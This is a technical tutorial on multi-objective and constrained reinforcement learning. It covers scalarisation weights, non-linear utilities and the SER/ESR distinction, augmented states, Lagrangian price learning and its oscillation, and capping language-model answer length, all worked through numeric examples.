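Even users who accept random choice may not get the mixture they want. At a price of 5/3, A, C and every mixture of the two score the same, so maximising the weighted sum need not produce the fair coin toss. Many algorithms favour deterministic policies and will return A or C. The price also has to be exact. At 1.6666, C scores slightly more than 0, and at 1.6667 it scores slightly less, so no mixture is optimal at either price. Lu and colleagues find that, in general, almost all weights select corners, and the few that don't will select one after a tiny change. Qiu and colleagues regard this lack of control as a reason to use a non-linear scalarisation instead.

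Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The bonus rounds off the flat edges of the set of returns, so each choice of weights has a single best return, which changes smoothly with the weights. For a single choice between A, B and C, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 0.2, the agent takes C 88% of the time at a price of 1.6, 50% at 5/3 and 27% at 1.7. The engineer can therefore adjust average use gradually, although each episode is still almost always a full attempt or nothing.

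The bonus distorts the original goal. With α = 1 and a price of 5/3, the agent would take B about 16% of the time, even though the coin toss dominates it. In tests on four simulated robots, Lu and colleagues' method learned faster and scored higher than earlier weight-based methods. On one of the robots, larger values of α made training more stable, but final performance dropped at the largest value, 0.8. *SURF* (2026) also adds a smoothing term to Deep Sea Treasure to find weights that spread policies evenly along the front.

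### Units and the meaning of a weight

A weight is how much one unit of a component adds to the score, so it has no meaning until someone fixes the unit. If course C takes 6 minutes and the price is 1 per minute, it scores 10 − 6 = 4. If a programmer switches the log from minutes to seconds and leaves the price at 1, C scores 10 − 360 = −350 and the agent does nothing. To keep the same trade-off, the programmer has to divide the price by 60. For a switch from kilowatt-hours to joules, the programmer would have to divide the price of energy by 3.6 million.

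For the same reason, equal weights do not mean equal importance. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 select C in the original units. In units half the size, C uses 12 and scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so the same weights select A.

A common remedy is to rescale the components to similar sizes. Dividing value by its maximum of 10 and cost by its maximum of 6 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal weights of 0.5, A and C then both score 0 and B scores −0.05. These weights amount to a price of 10/6, or 5/3, which is the price at which the agent switches from C to A. Equal weights on rescaled objectives produce this tie between the extremes, instead of selecting a compromise, whenever the two ends of the front set the scales and every other point lies below the line between them.

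Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, consider a robot vacuum cleaner whose task reward might be the floor area cleaned, with penalties for energy in kilowatt-hours and motor effort in newtons. They say that practitioners need trial and error to find weights that make such a robot clean instead of saving energy. Their algorithm replaces the weights with limits on each objective's influence. For each objective separately, it calculates how the action probabilities should change to improve that objective, subject to a cap on the size of the change. It then trains one policy to fit all the resulting probabilities as closely as possible. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 does not alter the capped change, so the choice of units doesn't matter. The designer still has to choose the caps, and a cap doesn't specify how much of one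 objective is worth giving up for another. A weight does, so it is a better choice for a user who knows what a kilowatt-hour costs.

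## Non-linear utilities, and why the agent must remember what it has spent

The owner of a robot whose battery holds 7 units hardly cares whether a trip uses 5 units or 6, but a trip that needs 8 would leave the robot stranded. A fixed penalty per unit of energy cannot express this preference, so the designer needs a non-linear utility function. A utility function u takes a vector of returns and gives one number for how good it is to the user. A weighted sum is a linear example. In general, researchers assume only that u does not fall when one component improves and no other gets worse.

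A simple utility for a budget b is

u(v, −c) = v if c ≤ b, and 0 if c > b.

Task value counts only if the agent stays within the budget. This rule is slightly less strict than forbidding overruns, because the agent may risk an overrun when the odds are good enough.

A utility can also reward efficiency. In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walking robot to maximise forward progress to the power 0.3, divided by control effort to the power 0.7. The robot adopted a crouched gait that saved energy, but it fell in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a second utility for staying upright cut falls to 1.7%. A non-linear utility can still produce unwanted behaviour if it leaves out something the user cares about.

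### Averaging before or after applying the utility

Returns vary between episodes, so the designer has to decide what to average. Let G be the return vector of one episode.

- Scalarised expected return (SER) is u(E[G]). It averages the return vectors and then applies the utility to the average.
- Expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[u(G)]. It applies the utility to each episode and then averages the results.

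SER and ESR are equal for a weighted sum, but they can differ when there is a budget of 3. The fair coin toss between A and C averages (5, −3), so its SER is 5. But A has no value and C is over budget, so the toss has an ESR of 0. Course B scores 4 on both measures, so the coin toss is better under SER and B is better under ESR.

SER suits a fleet operator who pays for the combined energy use of hundreds of vehicles, and ESR suits a robot with a single battery. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues also recommend ESR for policies that run only once, such as a rescue rover's.

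The choice between ESR and SER changes behaviour as well as scores. Kim and colleagues simulated a taxi that serves two groups of passengers, using a utility that favours balance between them. The ESR policy served both groups in every episode. The SER policy served only one group per episode and varied which one, so it balanced the groups only on average.

A utility can also apply to each step's rewards before they are added up. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits obstacles. Injury risk rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many gentle bumps do not amount to one violent crash. Applying the utility this way produces an ordinary reward at each step, so standard methods can handle it.

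Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several timescales. For example, a company may want to keep the average time per order low and also avoid the few very long waits that lead to bad reviews. They simulated three workers sharing three toxic tasks over 30 days. The ESR policy rotated the workers and kept each one's monthly dose around the limit, though daily doses sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER policy protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third. Multiplying the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together did not fix this, and the third worker got the most toxic task even more often. Combining criteria does not protect everyone if the agent can still raise the total by neglecting one person.

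### A trip with a budget of 7

Suppose the robot with 7 units of battery must first travel to a site. This first leg uses 1 or 4 units with equal chance and earns nothing. At the site, the robot chooses A, B or C, with the same values and battery use as before. Task value counts only if the whole trip uses at most 7 units.

| Policy at the site | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (4, −5.5) | 4 | 4 |
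| Always C | (10, −8.5) | 0 | 5 |
| C with probability 0.75, otherwise A | (7.5, −7) | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| C after a cheap leg, B after a costly one | (7, −7) | 7 | 7 |
| B after a cheap leg, C after a costly one | (7, −7) | 7 | 2 |

We start with the ESR column. A policy that ignores past spending can always choose B and earn 4. It can also always choose C, which brings the total to 7 units after a leg that used 1 and to 10 after a leg that used 4, so it earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. Choosing between courses at random gives an average in between, so a policy that ignores past spending earns at most 5 on average. A policy that tracks spending chooses C when it has used 1 unit and B when it has used 4. Both trips then use exactly 7 units, and the average is (10 + 4)/2 = 7.

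SER gives the last two policies the same score, although one never overspends and the other overspends on half its trips. The best policy under SER earns 7.5 without using the cost of the first leg, but it has to choose at random. Hayes and colleagues note that such mixtures are always enough under SER if random choice is acceptable.

Either ESR or SER can give the higher score, depending on the utility. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) notes that ESR never exceeds SER when the utility is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the last. A utility with a sharp budget cut-off is not concave, and always choosing C scores 0 under SER but 5 under ESR.

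### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation gives the site a single best value and uses it to value whatever came before. This works only if the past cannot change which option is best at the site.

With a weighted sum, past spending can't change which option is best, because it lowers every option's score by the same amount. With a budget of 7, it can. Spending 4 units on the first leg leaves B's utility at 4 but lowers C's from 10 to 0, so the best option changes from C to B.

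An agent that applies the usual recursion anyway makes the following mistake:

1. It looks only at future returns from the site, which are (4, −3) for B and (10, −6) for C. Both costs are below 7, so the utilities are 4 and 10.
2. It chooses C and stores a value of 10 for the site.
3. It adds the utility of the first leg, which is 0 whether the leg cost 1 or 4, and predicts 10 for every trip.

After a costly leg, the real total is (10, −10), which is worth 0. The error comes from adding utilities when the agent should have added returns:

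u(past + future) ≠ u(past) + u(future).

A utility without a sharp cut-off can also require the agent to remember what it has spent. Suppose the utility is v − c²/6, so that each extra unit spent lowers it by more than the one before. After a first leg of 1 unit, C is best, with a utility of about 1.8. After a leg of 4, the best choice is A, which is to stop, with about −2.7, compared with −4.2 for B and −6.7 for C. Past gains matter in the same way. Peng and colleagues consider an agent that wants to maximise the product of two returns and can add either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If the agent starts with (0, 0), the products are 1 and 0, so (1, 1) is better. If it already has (0, 10), the products are 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better.

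### Adding the running total to the state

The remedy is to use an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with what the agent has earned and spent so far in the episode. "At the site with 1 unit spent" and "at the site with 4 units spent" are then different states, and each can have its own best action.

Peng and colleagues give the matching form of the Bellman equation. Let g be the return so far and t the number of steps left. Without discounting, it is

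V(s, g, t) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, g + R(s, a), t − 1), with the sum running over next states s′,

and V(s, g, 0) = u(g) at the end. The agent applies the utility once, to the final total, and then works backwards. Treating the choice at the site as a single step, the value there is max(0, 4, 10) = 10 after a cheap leg and max(0, 4, 0) = 4 after a costly one. The value at the start is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

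Kim and colleagues turn this into an ordinary reward by paying the agent for each change in utility:

reward at a step = u(total after the step) − u(total before the step).

Over an episode, the step rewards add up to the utility of the final total, provided that u is zero at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the robot has earned 4 at a cost of 7 and then uses another unit, its reward for that step is −4. Standard single-reward methods can then learn the ESR policy, though a later section considers whether that settles the case for a single number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls tracking a running total in this way "stock augmentation" and shows that working backwards with the total in the state solves problems that the same approach cannot solve without it.

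An agent does not need a separate record of its spending if the state already includes it, as when the robot's sensors report its battery level. It also does not need one if its total is the same every time it reaches a given state.

### A larger state space

With whole-number costs and a budget of 7, each original state becomes nine states, one for each total spent from 0 to 7 and one for "over budget". If value also builds up, the agent has to track both totals. With 100 possible levels of each, every original state becomes 10,000 states.

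The agent also has to learn what to do in all these states. Kim and colleagues, who train from a fixed set of recorded episodes, note that the recordings must cover different running totals as well as different situations. If no recorded robot ever reached the site with 4 units spent, the agent cannot learn from the data what to do there.

Even when the state includes the running total, the agent needs to know more than the average future return. Suppose that after a low-cost leg, another course has value 10 and costs either 2 or 10 with equal chance. Its average cost is 6, the same as C's, but it exceeds the budget half the time, so it is worth only 5 on average. Chouaki and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the probabilities of different future return vectors. For each action, their agent adds the running total to every possible future return, applies the utility, and averages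 the results. Two objectives with 50 levels each already give 2,500 possible vectors, and each further objective multiplies that number.

Exact optimisation is often intractable, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes for Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the components. Peng and colleagues use an approximation algorithm that rounds the running total down to a grid, solves the extended equation on that grid, and comes within a chosen error of the best ESR. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas examining every possible history would take time exponential in the length of the episode. But the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With everything else fixed, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 16 for two objectives and by 64 for three.

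The guarantee holds only for smooth utilities, where a small change in the total causes only a small change in utility. A strict budget isn't smooth, because a total of 7.00 can have a utility of 10 while a total of 7.01 has a utility of 0. The designer can replace the cut-off with a steep slope, but a steeper slope requires a finer grid. The proof also assumes that the reward for each action in each state is fixed. If the cost of the first leg were random, the designer would have to model it as a random move to one of two states, each with its own fixed cost.

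In their experiments, Peng and colleagues used coarser grids than the guarantee requires. One test had a soft budget: the agent collected resources on a map, and damage above 2 units incurred a penalty equal to the cube of the excess. Their algorithm scored 3.4 on average, compared with 1.4 for the best of four alternatives and 1.2 for a weighted sum with equal weights, though other weights might have done better. It did worse in a taxi problem where the aim was to help the worse-served of two passenger groups, scoring 3.0 compared with 4.1 for a method that alternated between the best policies for each group. None of these test environments involved chance, so the experiments do not show how well the method handles surprises like the costly first leg.

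### The meter has to keep running

An agent with an ordinary scalar reward needs that reward only while it learns. After training, designers can fix the policy and remove the equipment that measured the reward. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on a running total of its rewards still needs them after training, because the total can't be updated without them.

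The example has two objectives, and the utility is the smaller of the two returns. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it observed the first reward, it can choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4 every time. If it didn't, it chooses wrongly half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

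In a video game or online trading, the rewards remain available after training, but this is harder to arrange for physical robots. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors or handle liquids while thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measured the reward. A robot that relies on a running total of its rewards would need such equipment wherever it works, and could no longer follow its policy properly if a reward sensor broke.

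Resource use is often easier to track than task value, since a battery gauge or a counter of tool calls is simple to set up. One way to pass on such a count is to tell a language model its remaining budget, which a later section covers. Task value can be harder to track because during training it may come from human judges or from tests with known answers. In the example with a budget of 7, the robot doesn't need a running total of value, because all the value arrives at the end.

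Vamplew and Foale propose a learned reward model for cases where true rewards are unavailable after training. The model predicts the reward of each step from what the agent can still observe. It is fairly simple to train, because the designer can record actual rewards during learning and use them as examples. But the model can't recover information that the agent's observations don't contain. In the two-objective example, it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), in every episode, and the agent would still have to guess.

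They then add a safe alternative that always returns (3, 3). An agent that can observe its rewards should take the risky route and earn 4, while one that can't should take the safe route and earn 3. Swapping in a reward model after training would leave the agent on the risky route with an average of 2. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise training the agent with the reward model from the start if designers know that rewards will be missing.

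In the budget example, a reward model would record the average cost of 2.5 for every first leg. If the robot saw only these estimates and training also used them to score each trip, C would appear to cost 8.5 in total, and the robot would learn to choose B and earn 4. If training instead scored each trip by its true cost, the robot would learn to choose C and earn 5, the most that a blind policy can earn.

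### Why a running total is not enough for SER

A running total describes the current episode, but SER depends on the average over all episodes. Suppose a fleet's average resource use per trip is capped at 7. Whether a vehicle can take C after a leg that used a lot then depends on what vehicles do after legs that used little. An agent looking for a deterministic policy can't work this out from its own trip alone.

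Ding and colleagues tested how much this matters for Q-learning, which estimates the future return of each action in each state from experience. In their test problem, Space Traders, a ship flies to another planet and back. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should take as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of its trips. The best deterministic policy takes the faster route out and the slow route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

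Only one of the 20 runs, each lasting 20,000 episodes, found this policy. Thirteen learned to take the slow route out and the fast route back, which has the same success rate but takes 19.9. Four used the slow route both ways, and two ended with a policy that succeeded only 85% of the time. When the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which makes the estimates less noisy, all 20 runs settled on the policy that takes 19.9.

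The cause is the decision on the far planet. From there, the fast route back succeeds 90% of the time, which looks good enough, so the agent takes it. The agent doesn't account for ships lost on the way out, because those episodes never reach the far planet. If it always takes the fast route back, only the slow route out keeps the overall success rate above 88%.

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies, all with the falling learning rate:

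- Giving a reward of −1 for a lost ship led all 20 runs to the best policy. After the researchers added one intermediate state to the problem, none of the 20 runs found it.
- Tracking statistics across episodes also worked in all 20 runs, but in none after the researchers swapped the time costs of the two legs.
- Choosing a complete policy before each trip, and sticking to it, found the best policy in 20, 19 and 20 runs on the original problem, the swapped version and the version with an extra state.

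Noise remained a problem even for the third remedy. With a constant learning rate, its successes fell to 14, 13 and 10 runs out of 20. A weighted sum limits the harm from a small estimation error, but a threshold doesn't. If the robot with 7 units of battery estimates C's total battery use as 7.1 units instead of 7 after a leg that uses little battery, it switches to B and loses 6 units of value.

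Choosing among complete policies also quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With three actions per state, two states give 9 deterministic policies and 20 states give about 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues suggest that policy-gradient methods are more promising, because they adjust the policy as a whole instead of separately choosing the action that looks best in each state.

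## Caps on average use: learned prices and random choice

A cap on average use fixes how much the agent may use, but not what a unit is worth. A designer can still train the agent with a price, by letting the price rise and fall until average use meets the cap. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with one resource, the agent has to

maximise E[v] subject to E[c] ≤ b,

where b is the cap. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares CMDPs with ordinary MDPs. Stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, are enough in a CMDP. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember what it has spent, as it would under a budget.

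### From a cap to a price

The standard method combines the goal and the cap in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[v] − λ(E[c] − b), with λ ≥ 0.

Here π is the policy, λ is the price, and the bracket is the overrun. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the cap, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays below the cap, the opponent does best with λ = 0, and L equals the task value. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the capped problem.

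For any fixed λ, the term λb is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise E[v] − λE[c]. This is the familiar weighted sum. With a cap of 3, the highest L the agent can reach at price λ is

D(λ) = max(0, 4 − 3λ, 10 − 6λ) + 3λ.

D equals 10 − 3λ for prices below 5/3 and 3λ for prices above it, so it is lowest at λ = 5/3. There D = 5, which is the value of the fair coin toss between A and C. This price is also the extra reward the agent could earn per unit if the cap were loosened. With a cap of 3.3, the agent could take C with probability 0.55 and earn 5.5, a gain of 0.5 for 0.3 extra units, or 5/3 per unit.

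Designers rarely know the right price in advance, so the learner finds it by feedback:

1. Start with any price λ, such as 0.
2. Update the policy to increase the average of v − λc.
3. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average use.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(average use − b)), where η is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The price rises when the policy's average use is above the cap and falls when it is below. It never goes below zero, because a negative price would reward the agent for using resources. Researchers call this a primal-dual method, with the policy as the primal variable and the price as the dual variable. Adding it to a policy-gradient method takes little new code. Policy-gradient methods reinforce an action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it did than a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes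 a constrained version that computes separate advantages for reward and cost. It then subtracts the cost advantage, multiplied by the price λ, from the reward advantage.

### Why the right price is not enough

Even with the price fixed at the correct value of 5/3, training the agent as in an ordinary MDP can produce a policy that breaks the cap. Szepesvári calls this approach the "scalarization fallacy". At 5/3, A, C and all their mixtures tie, so a standard algorithm can return "always C" without making any error. Only the even mixture solves the capped problem, because a mixture with more of C breaks the cap and one with less of C earns less.

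Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so she could play rock every time. But then Bob could switch to paper and beat her. To leave Bob nothing to exploit, Alice must also play each move a third of the time. Likewise, if the agent always takes C, the price should rise, and if it always takes A, the price should fall. The solution is a policy under which the price should do neither.

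His own example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. In the left state, the agent earns (0, 0) for staying or (1, −1) for moving right. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns (1, 1). The agent maximises the first reward while keeping the average of the second at zero or above. To simplify the arithmetic, he sets the discount factor to 0, so only the first step counts.

Let three-quarters of episodes start on the left, and let p be the probability of staying there. The averages are then

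- first reward: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p;
- second reward: −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5.

The constraint requires p ≥ 2/3. Since the first reward falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 2/3, which earns 0.5. A deterministic agent must either always move or always stay. Always moving earns 1 but averages −0.5 on the second reward, which breaks the constraint. Always staying satisfies the constraint but earns 0.25, half as much as the best stochastic policy.

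Under the limit on the second reward, each episode that starts on the right allows one move from the left. A quarter of episodes start on the right, so the agent can move in a quarter of all episodes, which is a third of those that start on the left. If nine-tenths of episodes started on the left, the agent would have to stay there with probability 8/9. No single policy is therefore best for every mix of starts, although an ordinary MDP always has one that is.

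If only slightly more than half of the episodes start on the left, the best stochastic policy earns almost 1, while the only permitted deterministic policy, which always stays, earns almost 0.5. No policy has a lower first reward. Szepesvári concludes that ruling out random choice can reduce the reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies.

However, with n constraints, there is an optimal policy that chooses at random in at most n states. An agent with a single cap on resource use therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

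### What is easy to compute and what is hard

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the best stationary stochastic policy with a linear program. Its variables are the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state, because value and cost are both linear in them. Linear equations make the agent enter each state as often as it leaves it, allowing for starts and discounting. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there. For the three courses, the program maximises 4x_B + 10x_C subject to 3x_B + 6x_C ≤ 3, with x_A, x_B and x_C non-negative and adding up to 1. The solution is x_A = x_C = 0.5.

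Finding a deterministic policy is harder, but designers may have good reasons to insist on one. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability, which suffer if what a website's customer sees or what a driverless car does is chosen at random. He shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard. The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Let the agent earn 1 each time it leaves the starting point, with a discount factor of 1/2. If it returns every m steps, its total is 1/(1 − 0.5ᵐ). For a network of N points, an upper and a lower limit can force the total to be exactly 1/(1 − 0.5ᴺ). A deterministic policy meets both constraints only if it returns after exactly N steps, which means it has visited every point. A stochastic policy might reach the same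 total by mixing shorter and longer loops, so meeting the constraints wouldn't show that it had found a complete route.

A single cap on resource use avoids this difficulty, because the designer can find the policy that uses the least, which is an ordinary MDP problem, and check whether it stays within the cap. But McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one cap. For any fixed number of caps, his approximation algorithm finds in polynomial time a deterministic policy that is at least as good as the best permitted one, but may exceed the caps slightly.

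The linear program also relies on a single discount factor, because the frequencies depend on it. Szepesvári cites Feinberg's 2000 theorem that checking feasibility is NP-hard when there are m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor. A designer who discounts task value, energy and wear at different rates therefore has no guarantee that a linear program will find the answer efficiently.

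### Oscillation, averages and final policies

Most learners have neither a list of all states nor known transition probabilities, so they use the alternating updates. Suppose the step size is 0.1, the cap is 3, and the agent switches at once to the best course at the current price. The price starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3 per round while the agent takes C. At a price of 1.5, the agent still takes C, and the price rises to 1.8. The agent then takes A and uses nothing, so the price falls back to 1.5. From then on, the agent alternates between C and A.

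The agent uses twice the cap in each of the first six rounds, and later in every second round. No single round ever uses 3 units. But the average over all rounds approaches the right answer. After 100 rounds the agent has taken C 53 times and used 3.18 units per round. After 1,000 rounds the figure is 3.018. This happens because the price is a running total of overruns. As long as it never hits zero,

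average overrun over T rounds = (final price − starting price)/(ηT).

If the price stays bounded, the average overrun shrinks towards zero as T grows, however much the individual policies swing.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to problems where the goal is to minimise a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. CMDPs belong to this class, and so does exploring all states as evenly as possible. Some of these goals have no fixed reward function with the same optimal policies. For instance, exploring evenly may require random choice, but any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The paper therefore sets up a game in which a "cost player" changes the reward from round to round and a "policy player" responds with a standard learning algorithm. The average of the policies converges to a solution.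 With the algorithms the paper considers, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that an average of policies is awkward to use because the designer has to store every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. The cap then holds only on average over that random pick. In the example, picking a new policy for each task gives roughly the fair coin toss, but keeping one policy gives an agent that either does nothing or always uses twice the cap. In practice, designers usually deploy the final policy, which keeps oscillating as training continues.

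Researchers disagree about whether the price should change more slowly or more quickly than the policy. Most proofs assume a slow price. Szepesvári argues that this can't produce the right policy when the solution requires random choice, because a slow price gives the learner time to solve each priced problem fully, and the solution is then one of the extremes. He simulated a problem with two actions in which the best policy takes each half the time. With a slow price, the price converged but the policy kept swinging between the extremes. The policy settled when it changed more slowly than the price. Proofs that a slow price converges may still be correct, but convergence of the price doesn't guarantee the right policy. His proposed method, which uses the slower policy, converged slowly even in this tiny problem, and he knew of no complete analysis of it.

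More recently, Lu, Lin and colleagues remove the ties by adding an entropy bonus, which gives each price a single best policy, as it does for fixed weights. With a bonus weight of 0.2 and a price of 5/3, the agent in the example uses exactly 3 units on average and earns 4.997 instead of 5. The price also has to move in small enough steps to settle. With this bonus, it settles at 5/3 when the step size is 0.01, but oscillates between about 1.5 and 1.8 when the step size is 0.1.

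They also add a small penalty on high prices and prove that the final policy comes within a chosen error ε of the best value and of the cap. If the learner solves each priced problem almost exactly before changing the price, the number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε². With one policy update per price change and a good starting policy, the number grows as 1/ε³·⁵. Halving the error multiplies this second bound by about 11 instead of 4, but the algorithm is simpler. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly below the cap. Doing nothing usually meets that condition when the cap is on a resource.

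### Damping the price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated oscillation as a control engineering problem. The usual price update adds up past overruns, which engineers call integral control. The price keeps rising while use is above the cap, so it peaks just as use falls back to the cap. The high price then pushes use well below the cap, and the cycle repeats.

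Their remedy sets the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P · current overrun + K_I · accumulated overruns + K_D · latest increase in use).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual method. The K_P term reacts at once to an overrun and disappears when the overrun ends. The K_D term reacts to rising use even before use reaches the cap, but does not react to falling use.

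Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The usual method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Adding the first term reduced the oscillation while keeping rewards high, and adding the last term removed the overshoot. Raising the usual method's step size also reduced the oscillation, but at high settings the price jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

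Units matter here, as they do for fixed weights. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the right price by 10, so the same settings adjust the price too slowly. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Training then ran almost identically with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Damping works on policies that change gradually, as neural networks do, but it can't help an agent that always switches immediately to the best course, because that agent still chooses A or C at every price other than exactly 5/3. Six years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that primal-dual learning can oscillate, and lists newer controllers alongside this one.

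### A limit on the total over many episodes

The company with 3,000 units for 1,000 tasks needs more than an average cap to keep its total within the limit. For such knapsack constraints, the learner in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) plans with a slightly lower average cap of (1 − ε)M/K, where M is the total limit over K episodes and ε is a safety margin.

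In the company's case, a margin of 10% lowers the cap to 2.7, so the agent takes C with probability 0.45. Expected use falls to 2,700 units, and the agent exceeds its monthly budget in fewer than one month in a thousand. The margin also reduces the average value earned by a tenth, from 5,000 to 4,500. Larger totals need smaller percentage margins, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of tasks. With a budget of 300,000 units for 100,000 tasks, a margin of 1% makes exceeding the budget about as rare.

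The margin also has to cover mistakes the agent makes while learning. The agent estimates rewards and resource use from experience, but raises its reward estimates and lowers its resource-use estimates for actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them. Brantley and colleagues prove that with an ordinary average cap, the average overrun shrinks roughly as 1/√k after k episodes. With a suitable margin, the agent stays within the total limit with high probability. The loss in value per episode becomes negligible over time if the total limit grows faster than √K. The proof relies on a null action, which lets the agent skip an episode without using any resources.

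Brantley and colleagues show that a policy guaranteed to stay within the total limit cannot earn more than the best policy under the matching average cap, even if it tracks its spending from task to task and reacts to good and bad luck. For the company, the best policy under the average cap earns 5 per task.

On two small grid worlds, their method needed far fewer episodes than earlier methods and incurred much less total cost while learning. But they warn that an agent exploring without earlier data will inevitably break its constraints sometimes. They consider this tolerable for an advertiser who runs out of money one month, but not for drug recommendations, where the designer may have to collect data in advance.

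### Capping the length of a language model's answers

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning often write very long answers, and every token takes time and computation. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao, Szepesvári and colleagues (2026) capped the average number of tokens per answer and let the price adjust during training. They used an average cap instead of a limit on each answer so that hard questions could take more tokens than easy ones.

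The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer with task reward r and length L scores

r − λ · max(L/b − 1, 0).

With a cap b of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5, and any answer of up to 2,000 tokens has no cost. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) updates the policy by comparing each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same question. The price then rises or falls with the average length of the whole batch. If the price reaches zero, training continues as ordinary GRPO.

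The cost stops at zero for short answers because the plain Lagrangian, which uses L/b − 1 at every length, failed in practice. It rewards every token saved, even in answers already below the cap. In a test with a cap of 1,500 tokens, the model's answers became extremely short and useless early in training. The model later recovered, but ended at 3,281 tokens and 47.4% accuracy, compared with 2,119 tokens and 48.3% for the clipped version.

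Clipping also changes which policy the method finds. With a cap of 3, courses A and B use nothing above the cap and C uses 1 unit above it, so their scores are 0, 4 and 10 − λ. The agent takes C until the price passes 6, then switches to B. Since B uses exactly 3 units, the price stops changing and the agent stays with B instead of oscillating. No price could select B without clipping. But B earns 4, while the fair coin toss earns 5 with the same average use. Clipping makes the average cap work more like a budget, because episodes below the cap no longer offset episodes above it in the agent's score.

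Liu and colleagues also put a ceiling on the price, so that a correct long answer never scores below a wrong short one. For rewards of 0 or 1, the ceiling is b/(L_max − b), where b is the cap on average length and L_max is the maximum length. They prove that this ceiling lowers the average reward by at most b/L_max. With a cap of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 tokens in training, this bound is about half of the largest possible reward, which is too loose to be of much use for their experiments.

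They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and average tokens per answer.

| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Original | 51.1 | 5,176 |
| DeepScaleR | GRPO without a length price | 48.4 | 3,484 |
| DeepScaleR | LACONIC, cap of 2,000 | 50.3 | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Original | 46.7 | 9,940 |
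| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | GRPO without a length price | 44.5 | 4,892 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | LACONIC, cap of 1,500 | 44.6 | 2,914 |

LACONIC cut answer length by 52% and 71% compared with the original models. The learned price doesn't explain all of this reduction, since ordinary GRPO also shortened answers by 33% and 51%, probably because training allowed at most about 4,000 tokens. LACONIC used 29% and 40% fewer tokens than GRPO, with slightly higher accuracy.

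The averages in the table are above the caps because the caps apply to the mix of questions used in training, where average length stayed near the cap. The DeepScaleR model averaged 3,976 tokens on the hardest benchmark and 1,556 on an easier one. The same thing would happen in Szepesvári's two-state example if more episodes began on the left after training than during it. An operator who needs a fixed average in deployment has to train on a similar mix of questions or keep adjusting the price.

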